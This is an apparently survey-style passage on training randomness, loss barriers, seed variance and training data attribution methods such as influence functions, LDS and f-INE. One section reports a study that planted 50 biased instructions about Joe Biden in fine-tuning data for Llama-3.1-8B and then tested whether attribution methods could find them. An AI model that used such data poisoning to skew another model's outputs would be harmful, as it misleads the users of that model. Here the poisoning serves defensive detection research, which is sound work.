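Two runs can end with different weights that compute the same function, for instance if their hidden units are in a different order. Researchers call this permutation symmetry. For example, a network with one input x and two hidden units can compute |x|, the absolute value of x. The first unit multiplies x by 1 and the second multiplies it by −1. Each unit outputs its result if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs. Swapping the units changes the input weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1), but the network still computes |x|.

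These two networks compute the same function, but averaging their weights produces a network that does not. Halfway between (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both input weights are 0, so the output is 0 for every x. Let the loss be half the squared error. If the task is to output 1 for the inputs 1 and −1, both original networks have a loss of 0 and the averaged network has a loss of ½.

The loss barrier measures this rise. For two models with weights θ and θ′ and loss ℓ, it is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

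ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′).

The first term is the loss at a point on the straight line between the models, and the other two subtract the weighted average of the losses at the ends. The two networks that compute |x| have a barrier of ½. Two models have linear mode connectivity when the barrier between them is close to zero. A high barrier rules out only a straight low-loss path, and a curved one may still connect the two models.

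An alignment algorithm reorders one network's units so that its weights, or the values its units produce, match the other network's as closely as possible. This is meant to remove the part of the barrier that comes from the order of the units. In the small example, it makes the two networks identical and removes the barrier. But reordering never changes a network's outputs, so alignment cannot remove a difference between the functions that two networks compute.

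Two models can also give different predictions when there is no barrier between them. In the two-weight model, every point on the straight line from (1.2, 0.6) to (0, 3) fits example A perfectly, so the barrier is zero. But the models at the two ends predict 1.2 and 0 for the input (1, 0). The barrier is calculated from the training loss, which doesn't measure predictions for that input.

### How small a change is enough?

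Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, used loss barriers to find out how small a disturbance can be and still change where a training run ends. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. At a chosen point in training, they copied the network and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies to the end with the same batches, the same random changes to the images and deterministic arithmetic, so any difference between the final models came from the change in weights.

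Some disturbances imitated an extra training step on another batch, and others changed the weights in random directions. At the start of training, an extra-step disturbance 0.01% as large as the initial weights led to a high barrier between the final models, as did changing a single weight.

The sensitivity faded quickly. The same disturbances produced much lower barriers when applied after 0.5% of training. Halfway through training, only very large disturbances, about 10% of the size of the initial weights, produced any barrier. Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start, using larger batches or making the network wider and shallower made training more stable, while Adam and weight decay made it less stable. Combining the wider, shallower network with the slower learning-rate increase did not eliminate the sensitivity.

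The final models might have differed only in the order of their units, so Kwok and colleagues aligned them and measured the barriers again, but alignment did not lower the barriers. They also compared how the last block of each network represented the same images, using a measure that ignores the order of units, and found larger differences where the barriers were higher. They conclude that the models had learned different functions, although a better alignment method might find an ordering that lowers the barriers.

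Pretraining made image classifiers more stable. A network fully pretrained on one set of photographs and then fine-tuned on another could usually withstand much larger disturbances than a network starting from random weights. Language models did not follow this pattern consistently. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, a text-analysis model, after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining, and the most heavily pretrained version had the highest barriers on two of the five tasks. Longer pretraining also made OLMo, a text-generating model, less stable in some tests on maths problems. Two fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained language model are therefore not guaranteed to reach the same solution.

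The distance between final weights can be misleading. It rose with the barrier for image classifiers, but had little or no correlation with the barrier for these fine-tuned language models.

### Varying one source at a time

If a tiny disturbance can redirect a run, changing any one source of randomness may produce most of the variation between runs. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) tested this in *The FID Lottery* by varying each source alone in image generators. The generators learned to turn random noise into images resembling those in ImageNet. Training mixed fresh random noise into the images at every step, which added another source of randomness.

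The researchers scored each network with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real images. Lower scores are better, and the average in the main experiment was 34.74. The spread between training runs was:

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of FID |
|---|---|
| Noise in the training objective | 0.336 |
| Starting weights | 0.294 |
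| Data order | 0.221 |
| All three | 0.438 |
| Hardware rounding only | 0.047 |

If the three sources had independent, additive effects, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) would sum, giving a combined standard deviation of about 0.50. The measured value was 0.438. Dufour and colleagues explain that the sources share variance because they all act through the same trained weights.

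A toy case shows how this can happen. Suppose the starting weights and the data order are each of type +1 or −1, with equal probability, and the model's quality is their product. Varying either one alone switches the quality between +1 and −1, which gives a variance of 1. Varying both still gives only +1 or −1, so the total variance is 1, although the separate variances add up to 2. Neither type of starting weights is better in itself, because the result also depends on the data order. Both separate experiments include this shared variation, so they overestimate how much a developer would gain by fixing one source.

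The results also fit the idea that the first disturbance causes much of the variation and later ones add less. Summers and Dinneen reported in 2021 that changing a single bit in the starting weights could cause as much churn as changing the whole seed. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, reproduced this result but found that it depends on how long training lasts.

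For the hardware test, Dufour and colleagues trained 24 networks with identical seeds. Rounding differences alone typically made their weights differ by 5–6% of their overall size, but FID varied less across the networks than across several sets of images from one network. Individual images can change while the statistics of the whole set, which FID measures, stay almost the same, so this result is consistent with the churn that Zhuang and colleagues found.

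Larger networks and longer training did not remove the variation between seeds. The standard deviation of FID across seeds stayed at roughly 1–2% of the average for all four model sizes. Among the largest networks, the best run needed 1 million steps to reach the score that the worst run reached after 2 million. These measurements all come from one family of generators trained on one dataset, so the percentages may differ for other models or datasets.

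### Repeated training runs of language models

A similar overlap between sources of variation appears in language models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a model with 300 million weights five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation in loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. Independent effects would have combined to about 0.0105, although five runs per condition give only a rough estimate.

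The most detailed public evidence comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). It added nine training runs to an existing suite at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, making ten seeds per size. Each seed changed the starting weights and the composition of the batches. The software shuffled documents before joining them and cutting them into training sequences, so the seed changed the sequences as well as their order.

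Models trained with different seeds mostly had similar average accuracy, but they often gave different answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Agreement with the first seed rose to about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. For questions with four equally common answers, a κ of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer about 62.5% of the time. Some of this disagreement arises because small models often have to guess.

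In two of the ten runs at the largest size, seeds 3 and 4, training loss jumped suddenly and final accuracy was far below that of the other runs. Statistics of their weights had begun to look unusual long before their scores fell. According to *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the kinds of training data that contributed at each stage also followed a qualitatively different pattern in the seed 3 run. A developer who trained only the seed 3 model could mistake a failed run for a normal effect of the data.

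*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with five of the seeds. The models became more alike between steps 16 and 256, while learning how common each token is. They then grew apart until about step 2,000, as they began to use the surrounding text, even though the loss kept falling. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started.

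The models differed most on rare tokens and on content words such as nouns and verbs, and much less on common words and function words such as "the". On rare tokens, they differed more after training than before it, when they all gave nearly equal probability to every token. A model's prediction of a name or fact that appears in few documents is therefore more likely to depend on the seed than its prediction of the grammar around it.

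There is less evidence from larger models, and the amount of variation depends on the test. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), models with 1.3 billion and 3.3 billion weights were trained on randomly selected documents, and their scores on a suite of benchmarks had standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.56 percentage points across seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences on several benchmarks between models with 1.3 billion weights, even when only the starting weights varied. At 3 billion weights, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found that the main results of a training method held for all three seeds, but the baseline score on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points. A method can change scores by less than that, so a single run may show a gain or loss that another seed would reverse.

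Models that differ only in random seed and look equivalent after pretraining can also respond differently to later training. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small language models on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the starting weights and the data order. The models' final losses were within 5% of one another. The researchers then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using examples where the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. Accuracy on questions that mixed the two groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

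Neither pretraining loss nor accuracy on familiar questions reliably identified the good models. When Yang and Park recombined the starting weights and data orders of ten runs, a run's original score did not predict how well its weights or its order would do in a new pairing. As in the toy case, a good result depended on the combination. Copying a good model's internal representation of the cities into two poor models raised their accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27, but training a poor model to imitate the good model's outputs did not help. The good and poor models had similar outputs but different internal representations, and this difference showed only on the new task. The task is artificial, but the researchers saw a similar benefit when they copied representations between seeds of PolyPythias-sized models.

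### Average accuracy and individual predictions

The strongest evidence that seeds matter little for average performance comes from Jordan, who trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. After 64 passes through the data, the average test accuracy was 94.42%, and the best run scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst. To test whether the best runs had produced better models, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02% better than average on the second, so their advantage came almost entirely from luck with particular images.

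Errors on different images were nearly independent. One image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If the two results were independent, both would be correct in 21.97% of runs, and the observed figure was 21.83%. Modelling every test image as an independent toss of a biased coin predicts a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.145 percentage points across runs, close to the measured 0.149.

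On a much larger set of images, those a training run gets right by chance would offset those it gets wrong by chance. Jordan estimates that the variance in accuracy between runs over all images of the same kind is about 20 times smaller than the variance on the test set, giving a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. A developer who wants an accurate classifier for such images therefore gains almost nothing by training with many seeds and keeping the model with the best test score.

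This reassurance applies when training is stable and long enough, and when new data resemble the training data. Jordan found real differences in quality between runs after short training, in unstable fine-tuning of a large BERT model, and on images from a different distribution. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports that the word error rate of a speech recognition system varied across six seeds by only 0.04 percentage points on recordings similar to the training data, but by 8.57 points on another collection. Averages can also hide variation within the original test set. Zhuang and colleagues found that the performance of a face-photograph classifier varied most for the groups with the fewest positive training examples.

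Individual predictions vary between runs even where the average is stable. The training data and recipe do not determine how a network will classify the image that 36.2% of runs got right. Earlier work cited by Jordan found that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as each makes mistakes. At 94.42% accuracy, they would disagree on roughly 560 of the 10,000 test images.

Suppose a developer removes one training example, retrains with a new seed and finds that the model's prediction for a particular image has changed. The new seed alone could have caused the change. Reusing the old seed removes much of the randomness, but deleting the example also changes the batches that contained it. If one of those batches comes near the start of training, the small change in its gradient may lead the run to a different solution.

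## What does it mean for a training example to cause a behaviour?

Researchers usually answer this question with a comparison. A training example caused a behaviour if the model would have behaved differently had the developer trained without that example. Influence is the size of the difference. In its simplest form, leave-one-out influence, the developer trains once on a dataset D and once on D without the example z:

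influence of z = m(model trained on D) − m(model trained on D without z)

Here m is any number measured on the trained model, such as its prediction for one input or its loss on one sentence. The formula has a single answer only if the same data always produce the same model. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that leave-one-out influence assumes deterministic training, which is not how developers usually train neural networks.

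### One final model, three influences

Suppose a new example B, which replaces the one used earlier to illustrate data order, has input (0, 1) and target 1. Fitting A requires 2w₁ + w₂ = 3 and fitting B requires w₂ = 1, so (1, 1) is the only setting that fits both. All three training procedures from the two-weight example now end there. Without B, they end where they did before, so the influence of B on the prediction for (1, 0) is:

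| Training procedure | Prediction, trained on A and B | Prediction, trained on A only | Influence of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | 1 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Sign descent from (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient descent from (0, 3) | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The three models trained on A and B are identical, yet B lowered the prediction in one case, raised it in another and had no effect in the third. The final weights and the training data are not enough to tell which case applies, because the cases differ only in the model that training on A alone would have produced, which depends on the optimiser and the starting weights.

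Some influences vary less. The influence of A on the prediction for (1, 0) is +1 in all three runs, because w₁ starts at 0 and training on B alone never changes it, so without A the prediction would stay at 0. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, looked for such stable relationships in neural networks. They found that noise from initialisation and batch composition often outweighed the influence of a single example. Few pairs of training and test examples had a consistent influence, and they recommend trusting attribution only for those pairs.

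Influence also depends on the rest of the data. If the training set contains two copies of B, each has an influence of 0, because the remaining copy still requires w₂ = 1 when the other is removed. Removing both changes the prediction under gradient descent by 0.2 or 1, depending on the initialisation. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) makes the same point with pairs of similar examples near a classifier's decision boundary. A model may therefore have learned from an example even if the example's leave-one-out influence is zero.

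### Averages, distributions, runs and updates

To make the comparison complete, let m(D, s) be the measured output after training on D with seed s, with the optimiser and all other settings fixed. People who ask about the influence of z may then want any of four quantities:

| Question | Quantity |
|---|---|
| How does z change the output on average? | Mean influence: E[m(D, s)] − E[m(D∖z, s)] |
| How does z change the range of possible outputs? | Distributional influence: Δ(P(D), P(D∖z)) |
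| How did z change this particular model? | Single-model influence: m(D, s₀) − m(D∖z, s₀) |
| How did using z in one update change this model? | Single-update influence: m(θ) − m(θ′) |

D∖z is the dataset without z, and E is the average over seeds. P(D) is the probability distribution of the output over seeds, and Δ is some measure of the difference between two distributions. The seed of the actual run is s₀ and its final weights are θ. Repeating that run but leaving z out of a single update gives the weights θ′.

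A developer deciding whether to drop a data source from the next model will train with a new seed, so the relevant quantity is the average effect across seeds or the distribution of effects. A rights holder who asks whether a book affected a model already on sale is asking about the one run that produced it.

Training noise limits how well anyone can predict the outcome of a new run. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the error of an attribution method into two parts. If the method predicts an output p for a given dataset and the trained model gives m, then averaging over seeds gives

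E[(p − m)²] = (p − E[m])² + E[(m − E[m])²].

The first term is the reducible error, which is zero if the method predicts the average output exactly. The second is the variance due to training noise, and no attribution method can reduce it.

In the two-weight model, suppose that gradient descent trains on A alone from starting weights a and b, drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1. As before, the final prediction for (1, 0) is 1.2 + (a − 2b)/5, with mean 1.2 and variance (1 + 4)/25 = 0.2. A method that predicts 1.2, the best single prediction, still has an average squared error of 0.2. A method that wrongly predicts 1 has an average squared error of 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.24. The random starting weights add 0.2 to both errors, so the flawed method scores only slightly worse than the best one.

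### Why the average can miss an influential example

If C replaces B, with the same input, (0, 1), but a target of 0.6, the only weights that fit both A and C are (1.2, 0.6), so every run predicts 1.2 for (1, 0). Without C, the average prediction is still 1.2, so C has a mean influence of zero, but individual runs vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.45. C removes this variation because it fixes a combination of weights that A leaves free. The mean doesn't change because C happens to fix that combination at the value where the runs were already centred.

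*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring such effects directly. Its options for Δ include the change in the mean, the change in the variance and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes in one distribution would have to move to match the other. In a small regression task, removing the example that most affected the distribution moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. Removing a different example shifted the average most.

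An example can also make an output vary more between training runs, for instance by pushing it up in some runs and down in others. On MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues predicted which examples they could remove to reduce the variance of an output while barely changing its mean, and retraining confirmed the prediction. A developer could use this to make training more repeatable.

When two training examples have the same mean influence, which is more harmful may depend on what the developer plans to do. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) describes two suspect examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point with probability 0.1 and otherwise does nothing. A developer who will retrain only once and wants a reliable gain should remove the first. If the developer will train ten models and keep the best, removing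 the second gives a 65% chance of gaining a full point.

### Influence within a single run

In single-model attribution, Ilyas and Engstrom treat the initialisation and data order as fixed parts of the training procedure. The variance term is then zero, and an attribution method can in principle predict the outcome exactly. To remove an example, they set its weight in the loss to zero, which leaves every other example in its original batch. Deleting its line from the data file could move later examples into different batches and change the run in other ways.

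A training example's exact influence in one run may be a poor guide to its influence in another. K and Søgaard trained a small network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, using 1,000 training images and 200 test images. For each test image, they calculated the leave-one-out influence of every training image, using the same seed with and without that training image. They then repeated the calculation with a different initialisation. The average correlation between the two sets was 0.043, and only about 19 of the 100 most influential images were the same, compared with 10 expected by chance. When they changed only the data order, the correlation was 0.112.

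K and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out influence from one run is a poor standard for judging attribution methods, and argue for averaging over many runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that leave-one-out is noisy rather than broken, since one example barely changes the distribution of trained models. Both positions make sense, because each leave-one-out value was the right answer for its own run but a very noisy estimate of the mean influence. The task was also easy, with accuracy between 95% and 100%, and many images may therefore have had hardly any mean influence to detect.

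The instability seen in small image classifiers also appears in online reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, called rollouts. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) compares three runs with identical settings apart from the seed. The behaviour being studied emerged in all three, but its measured strength was 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7. The paper also tests two signals meant to identify the responsible rollouts. One beat chance on the first and third seeds, and the other on the second and third. A researcher with only one run could have endorsed either signal and rejected the other, depending on the seed.

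### Influence through a single update

Single-update influence measures the effect of one use of an example. It compares the actual run with one that leaves the example out of a chosen update and then continues with the same later batches. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, credit this definition to a 2019 paper by Hara and colleagues. Large language models are often trained on each document only once, in which case a document's influence through that update is its whole influence on the run.

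The same example can have a different influence depending on when it is used in training. Suppose gradient descent takes three steps from (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1, two on A and one on B. If B comes last, it changes only w₂, so the prediction for (1, 0) is 0.9 with or without B, and B's influence is 0. If B comes first, it moves w₂ to 0.1, which reduces the error on A. The next two steps then move w₁ only to 0.87, so B's influence is −0.03.

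Wang and colleagues estimated this kind of influence during the training of a language model with 410 million weights. Examples seen during a very brief period at the start had a large influence on the final model. Influence then stayed small for a long time and gradually increased towards the end. These estimates were approximations and weren't measured by retraining, but another experiment supports the importance of the start. Selecting high-quality batches during less than the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit of selecting them throughout.

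Their analysis also suggests why early influence fades. Later documents on the same subject can teach the model the same things, so the early document makes less difference. A rare document with no later substitutes keeps more of its influence.

### How many runs does it take?

A simple calculation shows why mean influence is so hard to measure. Suppose removing an example raises the average loss on some query by 0.01, while seeds vary that loss with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a developer trains R models on each dataset, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.1 × √(2/R). For a shift of 0.01 to equal two standard errors,

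R = 8 × (0.1/0.01)² = 800.

That means 800 runs on each dataset, or 1,600 in total. If the shift were ten times larger, at 0.1, a hundredth as many runs would be enough, or 8 per dataset.

Even with 800 runs, about half of such experiments would by chance measure a shift smaller than two standard errors and might miss the effect. Raising the chance of detection to 80% takes about 1,600 runs per dataset. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey, gives the same scaling in general terms. Estimating one example's influence to within σ takes at least on the order of 1/σ² models, and a training set of n examples takes n times as many.

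Reusing models avoids that multiplication. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that comparing single runs was too noisy, so the researchers trained 400 models on random subsets of the data. For any text, they could then compare the models trained on it with those that were not. Separate groups of only 96 models ranked the texts in nearly the same order. The study measured memorisation, the effect of training on a text on the model's performance on that same text. This is usually much easier to detect than the text's effect on something else.

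Using the same seeds for both datasets can also reduce the number of runs needed. If ρ is the correlation between the losses of models that share a seed, the number is multiplied by 1 − ρ. With a correlation of 0.9, 80 runs per dataset would replace 800. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend this pairing for measuring the effects of training history. But if removing an example redirects training, as tiny disturbances did in the experiments by Kwok and colleagues, models with the same seed may be little more alike than models with different seeds, and pairing would save few runs.

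### Influence as a hypothesis test

Panda and colleagues first show how fragile influence scores can be. They trained a small network on part of MNIST with two data orders that differed only in the positions of the first two images of one class. Three established attribution methods gave one of these images a high score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later. The examples that each method scored as most influential also changed with the seed. Because the scores are estimates, these changes could reflect real differences in influence, errors in the methods, or both.

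Their remedy, f-influence, measures how easily an observer could tell whether training had included an example. The null hypothesis is that the developer trained on the full dataset, and the alternative is that the developer left the example out. The observer chooses between them by measuring an output, such as a loss. A type I error is deciding that the example was missing when it was present, and a type II error is the reverse. The trade-off curve gives the lowest possible type II error rate for each type I error rate. The observer can do no better than guess if the example has no influence, but can keep both error rates low if it is very influential.

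If the output follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in both cases, and removing the example shifts the mean by μ, this one number determines the entire curve:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

Here α and β are the type I and type II error rates, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. In the earlier calculation, a shift of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives μ = 0.1. An observer who sees a single run and accepts a 5% false alarm rate would detect the removal only about 6% of the time. With μ = 3, the figure would be about 91%.

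When two examples' trade-off curves cross, as they do for the suspect examples with the same mean influence, neither example is more influential in every respect. Panda and colleagues avoid this problem using a result similar to the central limit theorem. As training combines many similar steps, its trade-off curve approaches the curve for two normal distributions, so a single μ can rank all examples. This approximation may be poor when one early step sends a run to a different solution.

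Estimating μ by retraining would take hundreds of runs, so the f-INE algorithm collects its data during a single run. At many points in training, it calculates how closely the query's gradient matches the gradients of a random batch, once with the example of interest and once without it. It removes shared trends by subtracting the values calculated for a second model, then finds the threshold that best separates the values with the example from those without it. These values measure variation within a training run rather than between independently trained models, and how well the first approximates the second has to be tested empirically.

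In the main test, Panda and colleagues added 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden to a dataset for fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting model gave 40% more negative responses about him than one trained on the clean data. The top 20% of examples ranked by f-INE contained more than 60% of the biased instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities. Over three runs, f-INE scores also varied much less relative to their size than LESS scores did. The experiment shows that f-INE can find examples known to be harmful as a group, but it doesn't show that f-INE scores predict the effect of removing any one of them.

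### The linear datamodelling score

Because single examples have such small effects, researchers often test attribution methods on large groups. The usual measure is the linear datamodelling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in *TRAK* (2023). A tester draws random subsets of the training data, often half the data each, and trains new models on each subset. For a given query, the attribution method scores every training example, and its prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in that subset.

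LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the retrained models' actual outputs, averaged over queries. For each query, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(M(M² − 1)), where d is the difference between a subset's two ranks and M is the number of subsets. If the method ranks four subsets 1, 2, 3, 4 and retraining ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. LDS depends only on the order, so a method that overestimates every effect tenfold can still score 1.

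Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that LDS evaluates mean influence, since testers average the outputs over seeds. They propose variants that rank subsets by other changes in the distribution. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that LDS also tests only additive predictions. Removing groups of examples can have very different effects in two datasets even if the examples' individual scores are the same. For example, the leave-one-out influences of the two copies of B add up to zero, but removing both copies has an effect.

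Some researchers supplement LDS with practical tests. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), for example, checks whether methods can find mislabelled examples and select useful training data. These tests take less compute than retraining on many subsets, but they measure how useful a method is for a task rather than how accurately it predicts effects.

### How training noise distorts LDS

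The models that provide the correct answers for LDS are themselves subject to training noise. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out how much this lowers the score. Let λ be the variance of an output between seeds on the same subset, divided by the variance of its average between subsets. If a tester averages R retrained models per subset, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation falls from its noise-free value ρ to

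ρ / √(1 + λ/R).

Adding more subsets does not remove this error. The rank correlation also falls towards zero if the predictions and outputs are jointly normal, which was a good approximation in the experiments. Vary and colleagues estimated λ for three common tests, and their formula gives the share of the correlation that remains:

| Model and data | λ (median over queries) | Share left with 1 run per subset | Share left with 5 runs per subset |
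|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 48% | 77% |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 92% | 98% |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 85% | 96% |

On a typical CIFAR-10 query, even a perfect method would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with one training run per subset. For any one query, noise shrinks every method's correlation by the same factor, so it does not change their ranking within an experiment. Comparisons between experiments are less reliable. For example, a correlation of 0.40 measured with one run per subset corresponds to about 0.84 without noise, while 0.50 with five runs corresponds to only 0.65.

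The image classifier started from random weights, while BERT and GPT-2 started from fixed pretrained ones. This may explain part of the gap in λ, although the tasks and training settings also differed. The λ values for the language models don't include any variation that a new pretraining run would add.

Vary and colleagues propose estimating the noise and subtracting it. A tester trains at least two models per subset, uses the differences between them to estimate the variance due to seeds, and subtracts the seeds' contribution from the variance of the subset averages. If two-run averages have a variance of 2 across subsets and the variance between seeds is also 2, noise contributes 2/2 = 1, leaving 1. Halving the variance multiplies the measured correlation by √2, so 0.35 becomes about 0.49. On CIFAR-10, this correction with two runs per subset left less bias than averaging 20 runs without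 it. It can also reproduce the conventional five-run LDS with two to five times fewer retrained models.

Attribution scores are also noisy because they depend on which trained model the method analyses. Averaging scores from several models helps, and a similar formula predicts by how much. Forecasts based on two models, or five for the noisiest method, came within 0.008 of the LDS measured for larger groups of models.

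Using few subsets also biases the Spearman correlation toward zero. If the true value is 0.5 and the data are normally distributed, the average result with four subsets is about 0.41. Testers often average LDS over thousands of queries, which reduces random error but not this bias. Vary and colleagues remove it with a classical formula that combines Spearman's correlation with Kendall's, which counts how many pairs of subsets appear in the same order. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the correction gave the same accuracy as 96 without it.

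These corrections make LDS a better measure of how well a method predicts average outputs, but if a developer retrains only once, the model's output still depends on the seed. A λ of 3.43 means seeds account for about 77% of the variation in a typical query's output between single models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. A method with a perfect noise-corrected LDS could therefore explain at most 23% of that variation.

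## How is influence calculated, and what does it assume about the optimiser?

Measuring influence by retraining can take hundreds of runs, so attribution methods usually estimate it from an existing model. Many calculate how fast the model would change if an example counted slightly less, then extrapolate to full removal. Some of these methods use only the final weights, which leaves the optimiser out of the calculation, while others follow every update of the training run.

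### The influence function

The influence function calculates this rate for a model at a minimum of its loss. Frank Hampel described it in 1974 as a tool of robust statistics, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

Let L(θ) be the sum of the losses on all the training examples, and multiply the loss on example k, ℓₖ, by 1 − δ. The example counts fully at δ = 0 and has gone at δ = 1. At the minimum θ(δ) of this altered loss, the gradient is zero:

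∇L(θ(δ)) − δ∇ℓₖ(θ(δ)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to δ and then setting δ = 0 gives

Hr − ∇ℓₖ(θ*) = 0, so r = H⁻¹∇ℓₖ(θ*).

θ* is the trained model's weights, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes its curvature. The response vector r is the rate at which the weights move as δ grows. Because H⁻¹ divides by the curvature, the weights move furthest in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

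The method estimates the effect of full removal by assuming that the weights keep moving at this rate until δ reaches 1. A measured output m then changes by ∇m·r, so the estimated influence of example k is −∇m·H⁻¹∇ℓₖ. *Under the Influence* (2026), which gives a similar derivation, notes that in most recent work m is the loss on a query.

For example, suppose a model has one weight w, which is its prediction for every input. Its training targets are 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on each is ½(w − y)². The total loss is lowest at the average of the targets, w = 3. Each example adds 1 to the curvature, so H = 3, and the gradient for the target 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. The response is −3/3 = −1, so the formula predicts that removing this target would lower w from 3 to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 would actually lower it to their average, 1.5. With N examples, the formula gives (N − 1)/N of the true change, so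 the error is negligible in a large dataset.

The derivation assumes that the loss has a unique minimum, that training reaches it and that H is invertible, so the loss curves in every direction. Under these assumptions, every training procedure that reaches the minimum ends at the same weights, so the formula does not include the optimiser, the starting weights or the data order.

### Slight down-weighting and full removal

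The two-weight model trained on A and B meets all three assumptions. Its only minimum is (1, 1), all three training procedures reach it, and the Hessian, with rows (4, 2) and (2, 2), is invertible. But B's error is zero at (1, 1), so its gradient is zero and the formula predicts that removing B has no effect. The true influence of B on the prediction for (1, 0) is −0.2, 0 or +1, depending on the training procedure.

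The formula is right about slight down-weighting. The weights (1, 1) fit both examples, so they remain the only minimum as long as B has any weight. With B at 1% of its usual weight, 10,000 steps of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 give a prediction for (1, 0) within 0.001 of 1 from either starting point. When B's weight is zero, every point on the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 3 is a minimum, and the optimiser and starting weights determine where on the line training stops. The rate of change at δ = 0 contains no information about this jump.

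For linear models with a squared loss, the true change in the weights is exactly the formula's prediction divided by 1 − h, where h = xᵀH⁻¹x is the leverage of an example with input x. In the averaging example, h is 1/3, and dividing −1 by 2/3 gives the correct change of −1.5. For B, the leverage is 1, so the expression is 0/0 and the change can be determined only from the training procedure.

The formula can still be badly wrong when the minimum is unique after removal. Suppose the loss also includes a small weight-decay penalty, 0.005(w₁² + w₂²). The loss then has a unique minimum both with B and without it, so in each case every procedure that minimises the loss gives the same model. Removing B raises the prediction for (1, 0) from 1.000 to about 1.198, but the formula predicts a rise of only 0.002. B's leverage is about 0.988, so the formula gives about one-eightieth of the true change.

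The formula can fail in the same way for an over-parameterised network that fits its training data perfectly. With a squared loss, every example's gradient is then zero, so the formula predicts that no single example has any influence.

### Approximating the curvature

The formula is also hard to compute for large networks, because a model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries. EK-FAC, a common method, treats layers separately and approximates each layer's curvature with two smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it replaces a block of 10¹² entries with two matrices of 10⁶ entries each, then corrects the strength of the curvature along the directions those matrices define.

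These approximations often rank examples well but get the size of the effect badly wrong. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a scaling factor to correct the size without retraining any models. They multiplied training gradients by the true Hessian, applied the approximate inverse and chose the factor that best recovered the original gradients. The correction slightly improved predictions of how removing examples changes the distribution of outputs.

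### Are influence functions fragile?

*Influence functions in deep learning are fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) reported, according to Mlodozeniec and colleagues, that influence functions could not accurately predict the result of retraining with one example removed. In 2022, Bae and colleagues asked what influence functions approximate instead. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) derives the distribution of leave-one-out influences for linear models with convex losses, and cites both papers as evidence that these influences are much more brittle in neural networks.

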